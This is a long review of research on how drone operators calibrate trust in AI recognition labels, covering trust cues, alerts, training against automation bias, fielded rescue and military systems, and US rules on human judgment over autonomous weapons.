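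Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, had 57 people review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on a drone network. The software was right on 14 of the alerts. The researchers included wrong answers with high confidence and correct answers with low confidence, so that people could not simply follow the displayed confidence percentage. One group saw only the software's verdict, another could explore explanations on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chatbot about them.

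| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Correct first judgements kept when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but mainly by making people agree with software that was usually right. Accepting every verdict would have given 70% accuracy. The dashboard group did only slightly better, and the chatbot group did about the same. When people were initially right and the software was wrong, those using the chatbot nearly always gave up their correct answer. The alerts concerned network traffic, and operators may find it easier to hold on to a judgement about a vehicle they can see. Even so, a fluent explanation can persuade an operator to accept a wrong label as easily as a right one.

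### Alerts that pull attention to one robot

Confidence displays help operators who are already looking at a label, but operators also need alerts to tell them when a drone they aren't watching needs attention. Alerts directly address the main source of delay in the MIT experiment with strike drones, which was people not realising that a drone needed them.

*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, Aalborg University, Denmark, 2024) tested explicit alerts on novices, mostly students, and analysed results from 21 of them. Each person supervised three or six simulated robots that moved back and forth across a map. Every five seconds, another robot strayed from its path. If nobody steered it back within six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped. In half the sessions, an orange icon appeared beside a straying robot's name in a list next to the map, while in the rest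 people had to notice the deviation on the map themselves. In all sessions, a red icon marked robots that had stopped.

The alerts helped most with six robots. The median number of stops per two-and-a-half-minute session fell from two to zero, and people steered straying robots back about two seconds sooner. With three robots, they reacted about one second sooner, with no significant change in the number of stops. Alerts raised the average overall score with six robots by only about 172 points, roughly 2% of the 9,000 points a perfect session would have earned.

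More than half the participants said that when alerts were on, they watched the list and used the map mainly to steer robots back. Some lost track of the other robots. One described dealing with a warning, returning to the list and finding that another robot had gone astray in the meantime. Five participants wanted the warnings on the map, which would at least let them keep watching the robots.

Alerts also led people to step in when they might not have needed to. With six robots and no alerts, a median of 18% of the straying robots that recovered did so without help. Alerts reduced that median to zero because people intervened first. A drone approaching a vehicle may likewise correct its own label once it has a closer view, in which case an alert at the first sign of doubt would prompt the operator to check unnecessarily.

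Bahodi and colleagues' alerts were never wrong, because the simulator itself had sent the robots off course. Recognition software has no such record of its mistakes. It can flag a label when its confidence is low or when two drones' labels differ, but a confident error produces no flag. If the flags cover seven of every ten wrong labels, an operator who checks only flagged labels will miss the other three. Watching the list instead of the map made the novices faster, but it would be riskier with such a system.

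### Prompts after a questionable choice

An adaptive prompt appears only when the operator's behaviour suggests a mistake. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) infer the mistake by comparing who the operator seems to think is better at a task with who actually is. An operator who lets a drone do the task presumably thinks the drone is better at it. If the operator is in fact better, Okamura and Yamada call this over-trust. They call it under-trust when the operator does the task by hand although the drone would do it better.

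An online experiment tested the idea with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or study the photograph themselves, which took longer. For the first six checkpoints of the main flight, the weather was good and the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. Then a storm began, and the automatic inspection's accuracy fell to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout, and participants knew that people inspecting by hand averaged about 75% accuracy.

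During the storm, a prompt appeared when a participant chose automatic inspection and had also chosen it on at least one of the previous two checkpoints. The prompt came just after the choice, so it could affect only later choices. One group saw no prompts, and each of the other groups saw a different kind.

| Prompt | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct in the storm |
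|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

The people without prompts saw the sky darken, heard the thunder and had the falling reliability on their screens, but they did not inspect significantly more photographs by hand, whereas all four groups with prompts did. The written warning, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect. The group that saw it was also significantly better than the group without prompts at telling damaged roads from sound ones (d′ of 0.92 against 0.38). The differences in the share of correct answers were not significant.

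Even with the written warning, the group averaged only 72% correct. People inspecting by hand in the storm were right nearly 90% of the time, so anyone who had done every inspection that way would easily have beaten that average.

Okamura and Yamada suggest that the written warning worked because it mentioned the choice, which linked the cue to something people could do. But the warning was also close to an instruction, so participants may have obeyed it without changing their opinion of the drone. The experiment may not have detected this, because it inferred trust from choices instead of asking for ratings. Showing some participants false prompts would help separate the two explanations, because people who were judging the drone for themselves would ignore at least a few.

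The analysis also excluded 78 of the 194 participants because they had strayed from the route and run out of time, leaving groups of 18 to 29 people. If the prompts affected who finished, this exclusion would distort the comparison between groups.

Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment is unusually direct evidence that a cue can change how often people check. Their method would be harder to apply to several drones because, like the simplest rule for overruling automation, it ignores the time that checking takes. If a drone is right 80% of the time and the operator 85%, the method counts accepting the drone's answer as over-trust, however many other drones are waiting. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying the person's accuracy by a factor γ to allow for such pressures. With γ = 0.9, the operator's 85% becomes 76.5%, below the drone's 80%, so no prompt appears. For a supervisor of several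 drones, γ would have to change with the length of the queue.

The prompts also depend on an accurate estimate of the system's current reliability. The simulator had the exact figure because it set the accuracy itself. With real drones, an error of a few percentage points in the estimate could reverse the advice and prompt the operator to check good labels. If software can detect that its accuracy has fallen to 50%, designers might reasonably stop it from offering labels at all.

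Okamura and Yamada did not test prompts for under-trust. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a later method, Pred-RC, that covers reliance more generally. It predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a confidence cue, then compares the two predictions to decide whether to show the cue. This is partly meant to spare people from watching a display that is always on.

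### Reading calibration from eye movements

Eye movements are available all the time, while a prompt based on the operator's choices has to wait until the operator has made several. In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024), ten people watched a simulated air-surveillance map and accepted or rejected the software's alerts about suspicious aircraft and weapons. The software was set to be right 50%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants knew the rate for each session.

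Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after every six alerts, and the researchers used Guo and Yang's Beta model to estimate trust in between. They labelled a stretch of eye movements as over-trust if trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, was more than 5% above the software's actual reliability, and as under-trust if it was more than 5% below. They then trained a classifier to predict these labels from the eye movements alone.

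The most useful measures compared how long people spent moving their eyes between points with how long they looked steadily at one. A lot of eye movement suggested that a person doubted the software and was searching for confirmation. Long, steady looks with little searching suggested that the person trusted the software.

The classifier detected 88% of the under-trust but only 51% of the over-trust, which lets wrong labels through. It misclassified nearly all the remaining over-trust as good calibration, perhaps because people who trust too much and people who trust the right amount both look calmly at the screen.

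Wang and colleagues classified the recordings afterwards and did not use them to trigger prompts. As a rough calculation, suppose an operator over-trusts the drones 10% of the time, and the classifier detects 51% of that time but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the remaining time. Then 47% of its prompts would be false. Operators could learn to ignore the prompts, as they do other alarms that are often wrong.

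The labels are also questionable because they treat a trust rating as a probability. The experiment did not use drones, and supervising several would make eye movements harder to interpret. An operator whose eyes dart around the screen may distrust a label, or may simply be watching four video feeds.

### Fast advice or accurate advice

The timing of a label can matter as well as its content. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a single drone in poor visibility. As each object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if the software classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants had two and a half seconds to give their own answer. They worked with two versions of the software, one faster and the other more accurate.

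| Participants' accuracy | Fast, less accurate advice | Slow, more accurate advice |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Wrong advice was seriously harmful at either speed, but more so when it came fast. According to Baker and colleagues, this was because people followed fast advice before they had judged the object themselves, whereas slow advice gave them time to form their own view before the software contradicted it. This explanation fits the experiments Chen and colleagues describe, in which people who saw an image and the software's answer together relied too much on the answer.

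However, the experiment cannot separate the effects of speed and accuracy, because the two changed together. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to give the same advice early to some people and late to others. The participants also had only one drone and could always see the object, so they never had to decide whether an image was worth opening.

Fast advice also led people to make the same mistakes. When Baker and colleagues combined the answers of eight participants in simulated teams, the teams were right 74% of the time after fast, wrong advice and 100% after slow, wrong advice. A second operator may therefore offer little protection if both people see the same wrong label before looking at the vehicle.

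When an operator waits for advice during a check, the other drones wait longer too, and this effect grows with the number of drones. In the earlier queueing example with five-second checks, one extra second per check would raise the average wait from 20 seconds to 144 with eight drones, but only from 3.3 seconds to 5.5 with four.

Software could avoid some of this delay by classifying the object in advance and hiding the result until the operator has looked. But an operator who cannot see the labels has less information for choosing which images to open. As a compromise, the main screen could show how doubtful each label is without showing the label itself. The operator would open the most doubtful images first, judge each one, and only then see the software's answer. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

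## Training operators to check at the right times

An on-screen cue can flag a doubtful label, but the operator still has to open the image and read it correctly. Training can make operators better at reading images, teach them where the recogniser tends to fail, and build a habit of checking only the doubtful labels.

Under the earlier rule, looking is worthwhile when (a − r) × L > k × t. Practice with images raises a, the operator's accuracy after looking. Knowledge of the recogniser's weaknesses gives a more accurate value for r, so the operator might use 60% for a vehicle in snow and 95% for one on open ground instead of a single average. Habit determines whether an operator with three drones waiting opens the images that meet the rule.

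Skill at reading images can improve within one session. In the mine-hunting study by Knocton and colleagues, unaided students improved from 70% to 84% correct, probably through practice. If a recogniser is right 80% of the time, a student who replaces its labels with their own judgement gets ten fewer answers right per 100 when they are 70% accurate, and four more when they are 84% accurate. Teaching people to check more before they can read the images well could therefore make them less accurate.

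*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a paper on decision aids, describes trust calibration as expertise in predicting automation's errors, which takes more than knowing an overall error rate.

### Letting trainees meet failures first

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied how people check an automated aid, using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm and proposed a diagnosis. Participants had to click to see the readings that would confirm or contradict the diagnosis, and the readings disappeared after ten seconds. Participants also had other small tasks, so checking took time from other work, as opening a photograph does for a drone operator.

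Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the first of these experiments in 2008, with 24 participants. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had encountered failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that five of the 24 participants, about 21%, still accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test. These five had tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without checking them properly.

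In a follow-up study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used missed alarms instead of wrong diagnoses. They trained 24 engineering students and analysed results from 23. After a four-hour session on finding faults by hand, the students practised with the aid for an hour, with ten faults. For half the students, the aid gave no alarm for two of them. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it.

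The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Met missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
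| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

A warning alone did little to prepare students for the first missing alarm. But after that failure, the students who had only heard a warning did almost as well as the others. For missing alarms, the training was valuable because it taught people, when a mistake did no harm, roughly what their first real failure would have taught them.

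### Why missed alarms do not prepare people for wrong advice

Experiencing missed alarms did not help students when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The acceptance figures understate how little it helped, because the wrong diagnosis came last. By then, even the students who had seen no failures in training had worked through two faults with no alarm, yet 17 of the 23 still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

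One reason is that the two failures call for different actions. An operator catches a missed alarm by looking at the system when nothing seems wrong, but catches a wrong diagnosis by questioning a specific answer just after the aid has correctly noticed a problem. The students who trained with missed alarms learned to look around more during quiet periods, but their training gave them no reason to doubt an answer once it appeared.

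Missed alarms are not always a good reason to doubt a system's diagnoses, either. Suppose that half the images contain a target and a target detector's sensitivity, d′, is 2. If it misses 16% of the targets, about 84% of its reports are correct. If a stricter threshold makes it miss half of them, about 96% are correct. An operator who sees this detector miss many targets therefore has some reason to trust the targets it does report.

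A later experiment left a week between training and testing. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was either fully reliable, prone to wrong diagnoses, or prone to missing faults. In the three-hour test, those who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to follow the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. The differences in trust that the training had created disappeared during the test.

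Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function that people will rely on. For a drone operator, this means practising with unmarked vehicles, false detections and vehicles that carry the wrong label. A trainee who practises only with unmarked vehicles may become very good at searching images that look empty but still accept an "enemy" label without opening the photograph.

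### Whether one wrong diagnosis is enough

Manzey and colleagues tested how seeing the aid make a wrong diagnosis affected 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before another wrong one. The other half saw the same sequence without the early failure.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, that students spent about four hours learning to identify and manage seven faults without the aid. On another day they took a 45-minute test, and only those who passed continued. The results therefore come from people who had already shown they could do the job by hand.

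| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it: no earlier failure | Accepted it: one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The overall drop from 20% to 5% is large, but it is based on only 11 errors. Manzey and colleagues report it as significant (p < 0.03), while an exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.05. Nearly all the benefit came after the short run of correct diagnoses. After the long run, the two groups differed by only one person. The length of the run had no significant effect in itself, but the experiment is too small to show that the protection lasted.

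There is better evidence that the change in checking lasted for at least two hours. Among students who worked through the long run, those who had experienced an early failure opened 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. The gap did not change significantly over the four half-hour blocks. Trust ratings fell sharply after the early failure but recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, while checking stayed high. An instructor who used trust ratings to decide when to repeat the training might therefore repeat it too soon.

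The effect on behaviour does not always outlast the effect on trust. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a driving-simulator study in which trust fell after the automation failed and then fully recovered. Drivers monitored the automation more as soon as the failure started, and stopped the extra monitoring as soon as the failure ended. Perhaps the drivers could see that the danger had passed, whereas the next wrong diagnosis in the life-support task could come at any time. Wrong target labels can also come at any time, but operators supervising several drones have much more reason to let their checking lapse.

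In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. They found it among novices and experts. Their conclusion about training is compatible with the later experiment if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 students who had experienced an earlier failure of the aid still accepted the wrong diagnosis. More hours with an aid that works give people more reason to stop checking, and Parasuraman and Manzey also warn that simple practice does not cure insufficient monitoring.

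### Looking without seeing

In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 people followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Eleven of them had opened every reading they needed and still accepted the diagnosis, while the other seven had skipped a necessary check.

The people who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading when it conflicted with the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked what the readings had been. Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings needed to check it, but four of these five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although it was much lower.

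An operator who expects an enemy vehicle because of the label could open the photograph and close it without noticing the friendly markings. Training that rewarded people just for opening images would probably encourage this. Occasionally asking trainees what an image showed, before they see the correct answer, would reveal whether they had examined it.

In the earlier of the two experiments, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening more than 90% of the essential ones. This was a sensible way to save effort, but when a complex fault required them to adjust the system and watch the result, students whose aid could carry out the whole repair often skipped that step. The drone equivalent would be a check that requires turning the camera or flying past the vehicle again. Trainees need to practise these slower checks too, or they may learn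 to do only the checks that take a single click.

All of these experiments used only one aid and told people to check every diagnosis, so they taught people to be thorough rather than selective. If someone supervising eight drones opened 97% of the images, the drones still waiting could face long delays.

### What drone research adds

Before the simulated rescue missions, Hartzler and colleagues gave participants two six-minute practice sessions that included both good and poor flight-path recommendations. This practice may help explain why participants later accepted so few sets of recommendations without looking, but everyone had it, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect. Earlier experience with drones made no significant difference to how many survivors participants found or supplies they delivered. This is weak evidence against the value of experience, because only five of the 28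 had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. The apparent advantage of Lyons's fighter pilots also does not directly measure what a short course could achieve.

*Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) examines what one person needs to be able to do to supervise several civilian drones. ASSURE, a research alliance sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), carried out the study for the agency. The study describes the supervisor's job as setting goals and limits, planning the mission, monitoring the drones and their surroundings, detecting poor performance and failures, and making adjustments. It identifies workload, situation awareness and attention as important to measure, but does not establish which of them matter most or how they combine. It also sets out nine types of action the FAA could take to reduce hazards caused by human limitations.

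The evidence for these proposals came from computer models, task analyses and a review of about 100 papers. In one scenario, a person supervised up to 100 delivery drones, and in another, up to 11 drones setting controlled fires along a ridge. In September 2021 the project dropped its planned trials with people and expanded the modelling. The models can indicate where a supervisor would fall behind, but they cannot show that a particular course or qualification would prevent it.

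ASSURE's review also found no field studies that resembled the planned operations. Most participants in the simulations had neither a drone pilot's certificate nor other aviation experience. Few studies examined multitasking or task order, although an operator who checks selectively has to manage both.

Anania, a research psychologist at a US Navy training centre, discusses simulated crew members and uncrewed teammates designed to help people calibrate their trust. These are suggestions for training technology, not trial results.

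*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, January 2026) tested a system that helps pilots calibrate their attention, rather than a training programme. During live combat manoeuvres, simulated autonomy appeared to control the aircraft, and the pilots had to monitor it while doing other combat tasks. With the system, they performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload.

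Smith and Schnell tested this system as a cockpit aid by comparing flights with and without it, so their result does not show that pilots would divide their attention better without it afterward. Higher trust is also an improvement only if the autonomy was reliable enough to justify it. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, and an instructor could use similar recordings after a practice mission to show trainees which drone they had neglected.

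### An illustrative training session

The following example session is based on these findings but has not been tested. It would take about 90 minutes, with a short test a week later.

1. For 20 minutes, the trainee identifies vehicles in photographs without any labels from the software and learns the answer after each one. The photographs include snow, shade and partly hidden vehicles. The results give the instructor an estimate of the trainee's own accuracy in each condition.
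2. For another 20 minutes, the software adds labels and makes mistakes under known conditions. The trainee sees wrong labels, false detections and vehicles that the software failed to mark, and the instructor explains the cause of each.
3. For the last 50 minutes, the trainee supervises four drones and chooses which images to open. Feedback follows every decision, including decisions to accept a label unseen.

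Scielzo and Lin already used much of the equipment needed for this training, including a separate station where the experimenter controlled the accuracy of each confidence score and sent feedback.

Suppose the mission has 100 labels. Drones 1 and 2 run the same recogniser, which is right 95% of the time on open ground but only 60% in snow. Each of them labels 20 vehicles on open ground and 10 in snow. Drones 3 and 4 label 20 vehicles each, and drone 3 is right 95% of the time and drone 4 is right 70% of the time. The trainee is right 90% of the time after opening an image. The trainee loses 10 points for a wrong identification and 1 point for opening an image, so opening an image raises the expected score when its label is less than 80% likely to be right.

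| Images the trainee opens | Needed checks omitted | Unnecessary checks | Wrong identifications | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 17 | 170 |
| All | 0 | 60 | 10 | 200 |
| Drone 4 only | 20 | 0 | 13 | 150 |
| Drone 4, and drones 1 and 2 in snow | 0 | 0 | 7 | 110 |

Drones 1 and 2 are right 83% of the time overall, so a trainee who knew only each drone's overall record would open only drone 4's images. Knowing about the snow almost halves the number of wrong identifications. Because drones 1 and 2 share a recogniser, the trainee can also practise doubting drone 2 in snow when there is reason to doubt drone 1.

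Trainees should see their missed checks and their unnecessary checks separately, because someone who checks nothing and someone who checks everything lose similar numbers of points but need opposite corrections. The score should also depend on what the trainee could have known at the time, since scoring only by results would teach people to react to luck.

A real recogniser may make far fewer errors than the one used in training, so trainees could leave the session expecting too many. The last part of the mission should therefore include a long run of correct labels followed by an unannounced failure. Feedback should also stop before the mission ends, because operators in service often get none.

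In the test a week later, trainees would supervise the drones over new terrain and encounter a wrong label without specific warning. A comparison group would hear that errors were possible, then practise for the same amount of time with reliable drones. If the true error rates were the 20% and 5% that Manzey and colleagues found, the experiment would need about 67 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to count unnecessary checks, because a group that had learned to open every image would also catch most of the wrong labels.

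## Target recognition on drones in service and the rules for human approval

The experimenters set their software's error rate, so they knew how often it was wrong. In service, nobody controls the errors, the terrain changes during a flight, and the correct answer may never be known. How far the laboratory findings apply to drones in service therefore depends on what the software labels, what operators see, and how much checking the rules require.

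### Three systems and what their operators decide

Drones are already common in civilian searches. Trong-Johansen and Huse (2026) report in *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* that Red Cross volunteers in Norway took part in nearly 1,500 searches with drones in 2025. That figure covers drone searches in general, whether or not software labelled the images or one person supervised several aircraft.

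The mountain rescue service in Piedmont, Italy, runs recognition software on drone photographs after the flights. Trud's *Червен пиксел в снега*, which relays a BBC report, describes the search for a climber who disappeared in September 2024. More than 50 rescuers searched for almost a week before early snow stopped them. In July 2025, drones took more than 2,600 high-resolution photographs of 183 hectares in five hours. The software marked objects that might belong to a missing person, including the climber's red helmet. Bad weather delayed visits to the marked places, but rescuers found his body three days later.

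People still have to sort the marks, because the software sometimes picks out rocks or rubbish. Looking at a marked photograph takes seconds, while sending a team to the spot can take days. Marks that are mostly false can still save a lot of work, as with rare mines. Checking all 2,600 photographs at ten seconds each would take more than seven hours. If the helmet appeared in one photograph and the software wrongly marked 1% of the others, 26 of its 27 marks would be false, but checking them all would take less than five minutes.

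A search system from Novosibirsk State University in Russia runs target recognition on each drone. According to CNews' *В России научились управлять роем БПЛА без подключения к интернету* (2026), the operator uses an app to give each drone a route and a task. Each drone then takes a photograph every second and uses its own neural network to detect people. A drone that finds someone can signal the others to stop searching and return to base. The drones can send photographs during the flight if there is a data link. Without one, the operator cannot check a detection until the drones land with the photographs.

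In this arrangement, a single false alarm could end the search before the missing person was found. Four drones flying for half an hour take 7,200 photographs. If the network wrongly detected a person in one photograph in 10,000, and the errors were independent, there would be a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. Consecutive photographs look alike, so real errors would probably cluster and the chance would be lower, but the false-alarm rate would still have to be far below those in the experiments. CNews presents the system as a new development that could help rescue teams, not as one they already use.

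Among military systems, the Altius 600 and 700 drones made by the American company Anduril are closer to the laboratory arrangement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes them as able to recognise and track targets and work in teams under a single operator. Anduril has marketed the operator as a supervisor who can step in if something goes wrong, which is something like a veto. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call once an Altius has identified a potential target, so customers reportedly work by consent.

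| | Piedmont rescue (2025) | Novosibirsk swarm (2026) | Anduril Altius (2023 interview) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software marks | Possible traces of a missing person | People | Potential military targets, classes not stated |
| What the person sees | Marked photographs, after the flights | Photographs, during the flight or after landing | Not stated |
| What the person decides | Which places to search | Routes and tasks before launch, later approval not stated | Whether to engage or abort |
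| Drones per person | Not stated | Several, number not stated | A team, number not stated |
| Time for each decision | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the three fully matches the experiments. Piedmont has documented use but lacks onboard recognition, Novosibirsk has onboard recognition but its use is undocumented, and the account of the Altius does not describe what the operator sees.

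Reports on other programmes give a drone count or describe a demonstration, but do not document use in service. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) mentions a British test bed with eight drones for army experiments. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reported in June 2026 that the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one operator controlling several drones.

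The number of drones and how often they report determine how long an operator has to check each report. If eight drones each reported an object every two minutes, the operator would have an average of 15 seconds per report. If each reported one every 20 seconds, the operator would have 2.5 seconds, the longest that Shaw's students could look at a photograph. The students did not also have to plan routes or control weapons.

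### How accurate the software is in the field

The published accounts of these three systems give no measured rate of correct labels, either overall or for snow, forest or camouflage, so they provide no figure to compare with the 70% to 100% reliabilities in most of the experiments.

The Piedmont search succeeded, but one success is little evidence of how often the software works. A newspaper is much more likely to report a search in which software spotted a helmet than one in which it marked only rocks. The article on the Piedmont search also mentions SARUAV, a Polish program that helped save a 65-year-old man in 2021. Judging either program would also require knowing how often it missed someone who was in the photographs.

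Trud reports that drones are less effective in forests, dense vegetation and bad weather, and that specialists want to train the software for different kinds of terrain. The climber's red helmet was probably easy to find. A person in grey clothing on grey rock, or a truck under a camouflage net, would be much harder for the software to find. Only tests in those conditions could establish how much accuracy would fall.

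A recogniser's overall accuracy can change with the mix of terrain, even if its accuracy in each kind of terrain stays the same. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on open ground and 60% of the time under trees. In a test with 90% of the objects in the open and the rest under trees, it would be right 91.5% of the time. In a mission with 70% of the objects under trees and the rest in the open, it would be right 70.5% of the time. An operator who relied on the test figure would check far too few labels.

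Most of the experiments kept each drone's reliability fixed throughout a session or block, which gave people a chance to learn it. Okamura and Yamada simulated a storm that cut a drone's accuracy from 90% to 50% partway through a flight, which is closer to field conditions, but an on-screen indicator showed their participants the drone's current reliability. An operator in service has such an indicator only if someone has measured accuracy under similar conditions.

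Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure when targets are rare. If one of the 2,600 Piedmont photographs showed the helmet, software that marked nothing would have been right about 99.96% of the time. Rescuers need to know, for each kind of terrain, what share of the people or objects in view the software finds and how many false marks it makes per flight.

Those figures take many trials to measure. If rescuers hid ten dummies in a forest and the software found nine, its true detection rate there could plausibly be between about 60% and 98%. They would have to repeat the test in snow and on bare rock, and again after any major change to the software.

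Armed forces may not always collect this information either. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Those three may not have been target-recognition projects. But if nobody tracks a recogniser's errors in service, its operators have little beyond test results and their own experience to help them judge when to trust it.

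Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that operators' reliance can only be calibrated against a defined performance baseline. They also say that a test result carries over to the field only if the tested version, conditions, sampled cases and measures all correspond to those in service. Their paper covers AI systems that plan and act over many steps and excludes simpler recognition software, but the argument still applies to a recogniser tested over desert and then flown over snow.

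### What Directive 3000.09 asks of operators and designers

The main US rule on human control of these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a rescue drone. An unarmed reconnaissance drone that labels vehicles also appears to fall outside it, unless the drone counts as part of a larger weapon system.

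| Subject | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Which images a person must open, and for how long |
| Interface | A display that trained operators readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status | Whether the display includes error rates or the confidence of each label |
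| Training | Certification that operators have been trained, and regular reviews to ensure they understand the system's limits in realistic conditions | What share of wrong labels an operator must catch |
| Testing | Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and monitoring for changes that call for more testing | How to measure the operator's checking |

The interface must also make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. That should prevent an operator from thinking the drone is waiting for approval when it is about to act, but it does not help the operator decide whether a label is right.

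The directive is more specific about the software's performance than the operator's. It requires a senior official to oversee research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous functions. It sets no similar goal for the accuracy of a person's check, although its definition of failure includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and decoys.

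The directive also does not require a person to approve every target. It permits autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, but most of them need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, identify and rank potential targets as long as the operator decides which to select. A semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode does not need the senior review.

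Whether an operator selects the targets can therefore determine how much official scrutiny a weapon receives. But the weapon meets the definition of semi-autonomous whether the operator studies each image for a minute or accepts the software's suggestion at a glance.

The directive also allows an operator to select a particular formation of tanks as a group. Just Security raises the case of a brigade that launches a swarm at such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance found it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, their software has to identify each again. The operator has not checked these new identifications, and the directive does not make clear whether the approval of the original formation still covers them.

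In a 2016 statement that Just Security cites, the United States said the right level of judgment depends on the situation. A fixed viewing time could be too long for an incoming missile and too short for a camouflaged truck. This is a good argument for leaving "appropriate" undefined, but it is also a reason to set different standards for different tasks. Under the directive, setting them is left to the services and the officials who review each weapon.

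### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a memorandum President Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the January 2023 version. The 90-day deadline passed in early September. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that no new version had appeared by the end of that month.

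An earlier Pentagon memo, from January 2026, made it less certain whether human judgment is still required. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memo appears to drop the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate judgment. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still presented the directive as US policy in March. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*) covers notification when officials waive the directive's requirements, not how operators check targets.

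The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a planned move from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, the doctrine cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Neither statement explains how to tell whether an operator who approves nearly every label is relying too heavily on the software or responding correctly to software that is very accurate.

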